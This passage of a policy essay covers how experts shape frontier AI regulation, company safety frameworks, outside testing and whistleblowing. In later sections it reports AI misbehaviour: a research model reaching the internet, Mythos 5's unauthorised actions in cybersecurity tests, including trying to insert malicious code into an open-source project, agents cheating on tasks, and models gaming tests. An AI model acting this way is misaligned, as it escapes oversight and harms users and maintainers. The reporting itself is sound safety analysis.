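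The operative text of SB 53 also appears to borrow from the panel, though less visibly. Bommasani and colleagues recommend judging any threshold by how early a developer can know that it is covered, how easily anyone can measure the quantity, and whether outsiders can verify it. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to consider the same three points, in the same order, when it advises on new definitions. A similar list in SB 1047 included none of them. SB 53 does not credit the panel here, but the match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

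The public's right to report incidents probably came from the panel too. SB 1047 required reports only from developers, while the panel recommended compulsory reports from developers and voluntary reports from users. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September, says that the late amendments adopted this recommendation. It also quotes the panel to justify requiring large developers to submit to the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

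It is doubtful that the panel deserves credit for the other provisions. The committee's analysis appears to list the internal channel for anonymous complaints among the panel's recommendations, but SB 1047 already had one, including monthly updates for the person who complained. SB 1047 also had published safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protections. New York's legislature passed a bill with all three in June 2025, around when the California panel finished. California would probably have considered these ideas without a panel. The panel added a version centred on disclosure that the governor could sign without appearing to reverse himself.

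### What came from bargaining and company support

The committee lists changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Lawmakers dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030. They raised the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. They also replaced the Attorney General's power to adjust the law's scope with yearly advice from the Department of Technology.

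Some of these cuts went against the panel's advice. The panel had called independent evaluation essential because developers alone cannot fully understand the risks of their models. It had also cautioned against thresholds based on company size, since small firms such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek can build powerful models, though it accepted that exempting small firms could make sense if the aim was to help start-ups. The final law's main duties apply to fewer companies than the July version's did. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 partly because it covered only the largest models, yet he signed a bill with the same compute threshold and an added revenue test. The new bill's lighter duties seem to have mattered more to him than the threshold.

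Both sides quoted the report. Anthropic supported SB 53 and, in its letter, praised the bill for applying the panel's "trust but verify" approach through disclosure. It added that the requirements would formalise what it and many competitors already did. Because the panel and the companies both favoured published frameworks, their influence on the law is hard to separate. Anthropic's account also suggests that the law's main effect on the leading developers was to stop them from abandoning their existing practices.

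Three trade groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, used the report to argue against SB 53. They accurately quoted the report's caution about company-size thresholds. They also cited it as a warning against sending the state summaries of internal risk assessments, but the passage they quoted is about publishing details of specific vulnerabilities, and SB 53 keeps the summaries confidential. Both opponents and supporters of a bill can use a panel's report, and the panel has little control over how they do so.

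### The EU Code of Practice

The California panel wrote principles that legislators were free to ignore, whereas the European Union asked its experts to write rules under an existing law, the AI Act. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and respect copyright, and it sets further rules for models that pose systemic risk. These duties are broad, so Article 56 provides for codes of practice that explain how to meet them.

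In September 2024 the Commission's AI Office named 13 independent experts, Bengio among them, as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. They published three drafts of the code and took comments from nearly 1,000 participants, including companies, academics and campaign groups. The final version appeared on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the deadline in the Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

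Signing is voluntary, but developers that sign and follow the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while those that don't sign must show this another way. The Commission and the member states approved the code in August 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. These decisions give the chairs' text a more direct role in implementation than the California report has.

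The experts still had to negotiate. Developers had separate workshops with the chairs, which campaign groups criticised as privileged access. Between the second and third drafts, the chairs moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the risks that developers had to assess to those they only had to consider. Some members of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act protested. This weakened the text on that point, but it is unclear from the drafts whether companies caused the change or the chairs had decided that the risk belonged elsewhere in the law.

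The EU's experts had more success than California's in securing outside checks. The final code asks developers of systemic-risk models to bring in independent evaluators, with exceptions such as when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe. One likely reason for the EU experts' success is that the Act already required developers to evaluate these models, so the chairs were adding detail to an existing duty and did not need a legislature to create a new one.

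### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* to summarise the evidence on advanced AI. It does not recommend policies. Yoshua Bengio chaired the 96 experts who contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025. They included an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the United Nations and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The report records where the experts disagreed, including on whether AI abilities would advance slowly or extremely fast.

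The best-documented use of the international report in a decision was in California. The working group based its account of AI's abilities and risks directly on the report. The Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53 adopted the report's three categories of risk (malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks). It also adopted the "evidence dilemma", the problem that acting early may waste effort while waiting for proof may leave no time to act. The law's findings then list catastrophic risks from "malicious uses and malfunctions", including AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. The panel's summary had listed those three dangers along with large effects on jobs, but the legislature left out the effects on jobs.

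This is conceptual use that is unusually easy to trace, but it probably changed the vocabulary more than the decision. SB 1047 already included warnings about biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI outside human control. The shared vocabulary may still have helped, because legislators could cite 96 experts from many countries when they might otherwise have cited one side of the 2024 argument.

### Objections to panels

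Whoever appoints a panel can influence its answer by choosing the members. Newsom chose Li as one of the panel's three leaders. She had publicly criticized the bill he had just vetoed, and she co-founded World Labs, an AI start-up. But the panel's reviewers included Bengio and the law professor Lawrence Lessig, who had both supported the bill. The panel also found that evidence of serious risks had grown since the veto, which would not have helped a governor looking for an excuse to do nothing.

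Panels are slow for a field that changes this fast. California's took almost nine months, and the international report took more than a hundred people many months. The California report repeated the international experts' view that models could not carry out programming projects lasting several days on their own, which is no longer true. Opponents of regulation have also used calls for evidence to block it, as Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of the California report, acknowledges in Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025). He proposes passing rules that produce evidence, such as disclosure and outside testing, before the science is settled. California partly did this, but it removed the audits that would have checked the disclosures.

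Critics also complain that panels write vaguely in order to reach agreement. The California report leaves the definition of an incident to lawmakers, who wrote one so narrow that the theft of a model counts only if it results in death or injury. Most of the weakening in California took place in the legislature, where the panel had no vote. The EU's chairs wrote more detailed text, so companies had more reason to press them over each clause.

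Company involvement is harder to avoid, because developers know things about their models that nobody else does. Bommasani and colleagues propose using that knowledge and having outsiders verify it. This is a good reply to the charge of industry capture only if the final law keeps the verification, and SB 53 kept little of it.

### The proposal for NeurIPS

Some researchers think AI policy lacks a way for scientists to reach agreement before governments ask them. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) separates producing evidence, summarising it and forming a consensus about what it shows. He considers the international report the best summary available but argues that no institution forms a consensus. He proposes giving this job to NeurIPS, the largest gathering of AI researchers, which more than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024. He argues that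 AI summits are too political for this work and that smaller conferences carry less weight.

His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations set up in 1988. Governments and organisations nominate experts, and a bureau selects authors for their knowledge and for balance between regions, institutions and disciplines. The authors discuss until they reach reasoned agreement, rather than voting. Where they can't agree, they describe the uncertainty in standard terms tied to probabilities, and the report can set out dissenting views. These procedures address some complaints about California's panel, where the governor picked the leaders and comments appeared only in summary.

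One objection to expert panels is that AI researchers disagree too much. Bommasani replies that they don't need to agree on everything, and that a precise account of a disagreement is also useful to officials. This is persuasive for questions such as how well a test measures a danger, but less so for how much risk a society should accept, which evidence alone cannot settle.

Another objection is that NeurIPS depends on the companies the policy would regulate. They help fund the conference, employ many attendees and have staff in its leadership. Bommasani thinks NeurIPS can manage this as it manages conflicts of interest in peer review. But a reviewer with a conflict can step aside from one paper, which is harder to do when a large share of the field has a financial interest in whether governments regulate frontier models. The scientists who write IPCC reports have no comparable tie to oil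 companies.

The United Nations has since created its own scientific panel on AI, also inspired by the IPCC. When Bommasani's paper was published, the panel's role was unclear and hostile remarks by President Trump had put its future in doubt. Another source of consensus would probably help officials most with technical questions, such as which tests to trust. It would have done less to keep audits in SB 53, since the legislature removed them even though the governor's own panel had already agreed on the value of outside evaluation.

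## Working with AI developers as employees, testers and advisers

California lawmakers took compulsory audits out of SB 53, so an American expert who wants to examine a frontier model before its release usually needs the developer's consent. Some experts get it as testers or advisers, and others take a job at the company.

### How a developer decides whether to release a model

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, sets two thresholds for dangerous abilities. Before OpenAI releases a model that reaches the "High" threshold, safeguards must sufficiently reduce the risk. A model that reaches the "Critical" threshold also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, recommends safeguards, which senior leadership can approve or reject. A board committee oversees these decisions.

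Technical staff are therefore in a similar position to legislative aides. They influence what evidence the executives see, but the executives can overrule them.

During 2026 OpenAI added checks at earlier stages of development. It required a test of GPT-6 Astra's alignment, meaning whether the model does what its developers intend, before more staff could use it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It now runs frontier training without a live internet connection and can stop a training job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

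The November paper also covers safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, about a system's risks. Developers of aircraft and nuclear plants already write them. A safety case for an AI model might claim that the model cannot reach the internet during training, list the tests that support the claim, and explain what could make it false. OpenAI had set out guidelines for safety cases in September. It called them an "aspirational north star" in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* and doubted that it could yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation, because each new level of ability adds complexity.

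A safety case helps critics because it lists the claims that must be true for a system to be safe, and these are easier to test than a general assurance. But if OpenAI's staff write the case and its leaders judge it, outsiders can help only when the company shares it.

### Where an expert can enter

Employees probably have the most influence before a release review begins. A researcher who designs the test for a dangerous ability helps determine which models worry the reviewers, and one who builds a cheap safeguard gives executives less reason to refuse it. Employees who take part in a review can also ask for a delay or an extra condition. Outsiders see little of this because companies keep most internal reports and discussions private.

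Outside testers work under an agreement with the developer. Anthropic lists three organisations that have tested its models: the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

An expert without an agreement can still report a security flaw. OpenAI runs a bug bounty, which rewards people who report flaws. The company aims to acknowledge a report within three business days and asks the reporter not to publicise the details while it works on a fix. This route suits a specific fault that engineers can repair, but it offers little to someone who thinks the company is training its next model too soon.

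Advisory boards give experts regular access to a company, usually without a vote. In a short Bloomberg item titled *OpenAI*, Coulton (2025) reported that the company would set up a Frontier Risk Council of experienced cybersecurity specialists to work closely with its teams. This is evidence of access, but not of whether the council has changed a decision.

Experts can also publish a proposal and hope that a developer adopts it. The best-known example in AI safety is the responsible scaling policy.

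### From METR's proposal to company rules

A responsible scaling policy states what level of AI ability a developer can handle safely with its current safeguards, and when it must stop until the safeguards improve. METR, then called ARC Evals, published the idea in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) and credited AI safety researcher Paul Christiano with much of the content.

METR illustrated the idea with biological weapons. If tests showed that a model could guide a person with little training through building one, the developer would have to prevent such use before letting anyone use the model, including its own staff. It would also have to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. If it could not, it would have to stop developing further models with the same ability until its security improved.

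METR hoped that the proposal would appeal both to people who wanted to halt AI development and to people who thought it too early to worry, because development would stop only if tests found danger. METR also expected company policies to give regulators tested methods and experienced people to hire. It warned that voluntary commitments would not be enough, and made this clearer a month later, after some readers worried that it seemed to be offering such commitments as a substitute for regulation.

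The idea of a responsible scaling policy seems to have reached Anthropic privately. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dates its first version to 19 September 2023, a week before METR published its proposal. METR wrote that it had already been consulting several parties about such policies. The published proposal may have helped the idea spread, but it came too late to persuade Anthropic, the first company to adopt it.

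Other developers followed within months, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The British government took up the idea for its AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* lists nine recommended practices, and the first, "responsible capability scaling", includes readiness to pause. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks with risk thresholds, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. OpenAI (2025) reported on its progress with commitments from both summits shortly before a third, in Paris.

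The company policies vary in quality. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR counted nine policies with thresholds for dangerous abilities. Nvidia and the Canadian developer Cohere focused more on risks in particular fields of use, and xAI relied heavily on benchmark scores.

Lawmakers then adopted part of the idea. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice all call for frontier developers to write frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the company frameworks as a foundation for these rules. Other ideas were also in circulation, as the comparison of SB 1047 and SB 53 showed, but this proposal was widely adopted within two years.

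### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version. The table compares it with the original on four of the five parts that METR said a good policy should have.

| Part of METR's proposal | Anthropic's policy, 2023 | Anthropic's policy, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Capability levels, with the higher ones largely undefined | A map of capability levels, as a recommendation to the whole industry |
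| Protections | Stricter safeguards required at each level | Safeguards that Anthropic plans to adopt whatever others do, and more ambitious ones for the industry |
| Response | Pause if the safeguards are not ready | No unilateral promise to pause |
| Accountability | A responsible scaling officer and regular updates | Public goals, risk reports every three to six months, and outside review in some circumstances |

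The fifth part, evaluation, caused much of the trouble. Anthropic (2026) explained that its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were not good enough to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway, but its uncertainty made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act.

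Anthropic gave two other reasons, that governments had moved slowly and turned towards competitiveness, and that one company might be unable to provide the safeguards for the highest levels. It cited the think tank RAND, which judged that security strong enough to stop the most capable states from stealing a model was "currently not possible". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* adds the commercial reason: an executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

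METR had expected this problem. Its proposal allowed a cautious developer to continue scaling if careless rivals posed a greater danger and the developer had exhausted other options, including pressing hard for regulation. But the developer would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic rewrote its policy before reaching the higher levels, so it did not have to make that admission under the old rules.

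In its defence, Anthropic says it could have kept the promise on paper by defining the higher levels so loosely that compliance was easy, but rejected that option as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Publishing its reasons was more honest than quietly ignoring the rule. But the promise to pause, the part that would have burdened Anthropic most, lasted 29 months and never stopped anything.

The parts of the policy that cost less lasted better. Anthropic says the policy led it to build stricter protections to stop its models from helping with chemical and biological weapons, which it activated in May 2025 at what it calls reasonable cost. That is the company's own judgement, and it might have built them without the policy. Still, one would expect the less costly parts to last better when a rule depends on one company's willingness to keep it.

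The new laws make it harder for a developer to abandon its framework, but the developer may still be able to weaken it as easily as before. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish but lets them decide most of the contents. Anthropic had issued three further versions of its framework by 26 May 2026. Two days later, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document that matched its practices to Californian and EU law and kept its Preparedness Framework as the basis. Some of OpenAI's internal practices go beyond the legal requirements, and OpenAI can presumably change those more freely.

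### What government testers changed

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described flaws that government testers had found in their systems. OpenAI's account is *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), and Anthropic's is *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

| System | Tester | What the tester reported | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
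| OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user | CAISI | Two previously unknown security flaws | Fixed them within one business day |
| OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse | AISI | More than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports | Changed the product, its enforcement or its filters in response to some of them |
| Anthropic's filters for harmful requests and answers | CAISI and AISI | A range of weaknesses, with no total given | Patched some and redesigned the safeguards after one finding |

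Under certain conditions, a skilled attacker could have used the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent to take control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, and found that they were dangerous only after more work.

OpenAI and Anthropic both stress that the testers needed unusual access. The companies gave them unfinished safeguards, versions of their models with some protections removed, and internal documents. AISI and OpenAI met about once a week from May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 in August. Anthropic was in daily contact with the testers during critical phases. It concluded that sustained work uncovers more complex flaws than a single evaluation, while public bug bounties bring in a larger and more varied set of reports.

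These accounts are among the best evidence of expert influence on a developer. A tester reported a specific flaw that the company had not found, and the company repaired it almost at once. Another tester might have found the flaw later, but the early repair still counts as influence.

The evidence is weaker because the companies wrote it themselves. The UK AI Security Institute and NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, welcomed the accounts and directed readers to them, but added no separate count of flaws that the companies had left open. The fixes also suited the companies, which do not want attackers to take over their products. The testers made the products safer, but there is no sign that they affected whether or when the companies released them. Neither company mentioned a release that testers had delayed or prevented.

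### Access that a company can withdraw

AISI's findings can also embarrass a developer, as its 2026 tests showed. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them involving Anthropic's Mythos 5, in 10 of 122 cybersecurity test runs. One agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, but a person rejected it. Investigators found no real-world harm.

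The institute had allowed internet access and switched off the developer's cybersecurity safeguards, so these figures do not describe ordinary use. Anthropic acknowledged failures in both its security controls and the model's behaviour. It paused some outside cybersecurity tests and tightened containment and monitoring. In its later simulations, severely harmful actions occurred in about 80 percent of runs with Mythos 5 and about 30 percent with Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's review also covered other security tests, so the improvement cannot be credited to AISI alone.

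Anthropic then launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting AISI test it first. According to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model, and the company had not explained why. Retaliation is one possible explanation, but only selected American organisations could use the model, and the US government had temporarily restricted exports of its predecessor in June.

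Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that both companies might hold back new models after the White House reportedly asked that American testers go first. Weeks earlier, AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. On 1 December it published results for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, so its access to OpenAI's models had not ended.

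AISI could not insist on testing Mythos 5.1, because the arrangement was voluntary. Ticong points out that a later review can still find problems, but too late for the developer to change the safeguards before launch. A tester that depends on being invited back also has a reason to be tactful about what it publishes, though AISI did publish the Mythos 5 findings.

### Assessors inside OpenAI

In November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a closer arrangement, in which four outside groups would work with its internal systems. IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

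- Apollo Research is examining whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- METR is assessing alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a type of training that rewards a model for good results.
- Transluce is looking for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire is analysing models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers, and will publish what it finds.

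An assessor may see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the task. Apollo has a team of six for four months and will publish two reports.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes Apollo's confidentiality terms with OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers would then know that information was missing, but they would have to trust Apollo about how important it was.

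OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-level access" in September, but thezvi argues that these terms fall short of it. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, makes a similar complaint in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report copied by HeadTopics. Von Arx said that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before any substantive conversation.

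OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. The lack of standards is a fair point, but the approval rule weakens the assessment where it could be most useful, because an employee with a worry that management doesn't share may prefer to stay silent.

### The auditors due by the end of 2026

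An accord with the White House gives Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX until 31 December 2026 to set up internal safety teams and bring in outside auditors. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies are also to announce a process for internal controls by that date, including checks that models do not get into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

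In principle, this provides a check that California's legislators removed from SB 53. But the accord is nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). A company that hires a weak auditor, or ignores a good one, would face embarrassment but no penalty under the accord. The milestones Reuters lists include no duty to publish the auditor's findings.

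An auditor whose income comes from a few large developers also has reason to avoid a verdict that would lose it a client. Anthropic's new policy calls for reviewers without major conflicts of interest, and OpenAI's agreements with its assessors cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Such rules can address cases where a reviewer owns shares in the company or recently worked there, but they do less about the auditor's wish to be hired again. A common fund or public body that chose and paid the auditors would reduce that pressure more. Anthropic acknowledged in February that its policy did not yet require outside review of its current models, although it was running pilots.

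### Whether insiders achieve more

People who favor taking a job at a developer argue that employees can act on problems that outsiders can only describe. Employees can study unreleased models, learn which safeguards engineers could add within a month, and speak up before executives decide. An Anthropic researcher who had spent three years at MIRI, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, made a related argument in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). The researcher wrote that campaigners for a pause in AI development were building useful public support but lacked a coherent policy, while responsible scaling policies (RSPs) were concrete and a necessary first step.

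Critics reply that insiders come to share the company's outlook. Employees earn salaries and often shares, admire their colleagues, and regularly hear that a less careful rival will build the same system if they hesitate. Over time, they can start to see the company's constraints as unchangeable. They lose some freedom to speak in public, and an exit agreement can extend that restriction after they leave. The company can also point to their presence as evidence that it takes safety seriously.

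The 2023 argument for Anthropic's policy presented it as a way to get pauses, but by 2026 the company had dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, partly because of its competitors. Critics can cite this as evidence that the company absorbed the experts who joined it. Defenders can answer that circumstances had changed and that insiders who stayed still obtained risk reports and stronger safeguards. Anthropic's published reasons would look much the same whichever side is right.

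Employees who disagree strongly tend to leave, so those who remain will look contented even if the company changed nobody's mind. Comparing current employees with outside critics therefore would not settle the matter. A better test would follow everyone who joined a safety team in a given year, including those who left, and record which of their proposals the company adopted and how much each one cost it. Nobody seems to have run such a study, which would need internal records that companies rarely release.

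The public record includes at least one costly decision, OpenAI's 11-day halt to training and evaluation in September 2026. The halt shows that a developer will stop for a while after a clear failure, but not that staff could have persuaded OpenAI to stop by argument alone, before a model had reached the internet.

Someone deciding whether to join a developer also has to consider who would otherwise get the job. If an equally careful researcher would do the same work, the newcomer adds little, even in an influential post. A newcomer adds more if they have a rare skill or would object when the next candidate would not. That willingness to object is the quality most at risk as recruits adopt the company's views, so it makes sense for them to write down before starting which decisions would be reason to leave, and to give the list to a friend outside the company.

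## Public pressure on AI developers

An expert whose objections a developer has ignored can make them public. Executives don't have to answer a newspaper article or an open letter, so publicity works only if it affects people the company depends on: its staff, customers and investors, and the legislators who could regulate it.

### How publicity puts pressure on a company

Frontier developers compete for a fairly small pool of researchers, who can find other work quickly. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, staff protested and Microsoft offered a job to anyone who wanted to leave. Fortune (2023) credits the threat of a mass departure with ending the board's attempt to remove him. A researcher acting alone cannot make that threat, but can publish something that angers colleagues or discourages recruits.

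Researchers who publish test results can give customers a reason to switch to another model. However, it is hard to find a case in which safety findings alone drove away enough customers to change a developer's plans.

Investors have the most power over a company when it needs their money, so critics can time a statement to coincide with a share offering. But investors want returns, and they may see a warning that a product is dangerously powerful as good news. In the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026), experts said the two companies' own calls for caution could help them appeal to investors before going public.

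A developer may also make a concession to prevent a law from passing. Researchers can supply evidence and testimony, but only legislators can make the threat of a law credible. The developer's staff are the easiest group for one researcher to reach, because a single leaked document may be enough.

### The OpenAI exit agreements

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, revealed that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that barred them for life from criticising the company or acknowledging that the agreement existed (quoted in Willison, 2024). Anyone who refused to sign, or broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. For many people this was probably worth millions of dollars.

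Several employees had already objected in private. Vox's second report (2024) describes termination papers that expired after seven days. When one employee asked for another week to review them, a company representative insisted on the deadline. A second asked for two more weeks and received a warning about their equity. A third declined to sign and consulted a lawyer, and the company then said he could not take part in future company-run tender offers, where staff can sell their shares.

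Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 and told the company he could not sign its non-disparagement agreement because he thought the policy was unethical. OpenAI accepted his decision and kept the policy. In a discussion started by simeon_c, Kokotajlo estimated that the equity he gave up was about 85 percent of his family's net worth.

Piper's first article appeared on Friday 17 May. On the same day Jan Leike, who had just resigned as co-leader of OpenAI's team on long-term AI risks, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

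On Saturday Altman apologised. He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the clause. He also said the company had been correcting its exit paperwork for about a month, and he invited former employees worried about an old agreement to contact him.

On Monday 20 May, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw a ChatGPT voice that sounded like the actress Scarlett Johansson, so its executives were dealing with two embarrassments at once.

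On Wednesday Altman and two other executives answered questions about the agreements at the weekly staff meeting, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). Piper published her second article that day, along with the documents. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed a letter telling a departing employee to sign a release within 60 days to keep their equity. Altman had signed the 2023 incorporation papers that gave the company broad power to cancel equity. By that evening OpenAI had told Vox that it would remove the ban on criticism from its standard paperwork and release former employees from it.

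On Thursday 23 May, six days after the first article, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not, whether or not they had signed. It also released them from non-disparagement clauses, except where both sides had promised not to criticise each other, according to a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) describes the release as covering a majority of former staff. Piper also noted that OpenAI had not promised to let its critics take part in future tender offers.

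Altman's claim that a correction was already under way is the main reason to doubt that publicity caused the change. Kwon told staff that his team had noticed the clause about a month earlier. But OpenAI was still pressing departing employees to sign that spring. On Saturday it offered help only to people who asked, and by Wednesday it was offering a general release. Publicity at least sped up and broadened the correction.

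Press coverage and staff pressure probably worked together. Current employees had not known that their own pay was at risk, because the agreement was secret, and they all learned it at once from Piper's article. Her sources described a "firestorm" inside the company.

### From one company's contracts to whistleblower law

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies asked all advanced developers for similar protection. Whistleblowers Blog counts 11 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. All four signers who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous. The letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024), contains four demands:

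- Companies should not ban criticism about risk, or punish it by blocking someone's equity.
- Employees should have an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert body.
- Companies should support open criticism, provided that critics protect trade secrets.
- Companies should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

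The last demand drew the strongest objection. Joshua Achiam, then a researcher at OpenAI, argued that it would let safety staff disclose secrets on their own judgement, and that product teams would stop inviting them to sensitive meetings. The signers had partly anticipated this by accepting that employees should first use an adequate anonymous process, once one existed, so the disagreement is about who decides that a process has failed.

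No developer seems to have accepted all four of the letter's demands, but William Saunders, one of the signers, attached its full text to his testimony to a US Senate committee on 17 September 2024. Saunders (2024) also asked for an independent oversight body and compulsory sharing of test results. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley, who by then chaired the committee, introduced a federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers.

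"A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" argued that ordinary whistleblower law covers illegal conduct, while many AI risks arise from conduct that is legal. California was the first to legislate after the letter. SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed almost 16 months later, protects certain employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities, even if the developer has not broken the law. It does not protect people who go to the press. The letter deserves only part of the credit, since California was already debating SB 1047 when it appeared and the governor's panel later raised the same point. The EU's AI Act also extends existing whistleblower law to breaches of the Act, but governments gave it final approval two weeks before the letter was published.

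OpenAI published its full whistleblowing policy after the press exposed the restrictive clauses in its exit agreements. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, reported in the summer 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index* that OpenAI was the only one of seven developers to have published its full policy.

### A political donation

OpenAI's staff put similar pressure on the company's president, Greg Brockman, in 2026. He and his wife had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a US group that can spend unlimited sums on elections) opposed to strict AI rules. At a tense meeting in May, employees pressed OpenAI's head of global affairs to clarify the company's relationship with the group, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. On 1 June, OpenAI published a statement distancing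 itself from the group. Transformer objected that one of the super PAC's operatives had described OpenAI as a "corporate funder" with "a say".

In late September, Brockman told staff that he had no plans to give the super PAC a second $25 million (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) credits the staff for this decision, while Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, credited progressives' campaign against the super PAC. Brockman's message, quoted in Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'*, supports the staff explanation, because in it he called the group "so much of a distraction for people here".

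The concession was limited. He did not ask for the first $25 million back. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reported in October that the group was trying to influence at least 48 congressional races. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders had given the group twice as much as the Brockmans had.

### Safety ratings

A published rating puts steady pressure on several companies at once. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, independent reviewers grade developers on subjects such as risk assessment and governance. Anthropic received the best grade in the first edition, a C in December 2024, and a C+ seven months later. The higher grade is weak evidence that the index had any effect, because Anthropic could have improved for its own reasons and the institute had also changed its list of indicators. A letter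 grade also combines so many things that an executive can dispute the method instead of correcting a fault.

In early December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published results from its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 percent, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, at 62.8 percent.

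It is too early to see any effect. But Google can hardly call a low rate impossible when another of its models has one, and engineers can work on lowering the rate without changing the company's strategy. They could also train a model to behave well only in those 25 scenarios, so the tracker won't stay useful unless Gray Swan keeps changing its tests.

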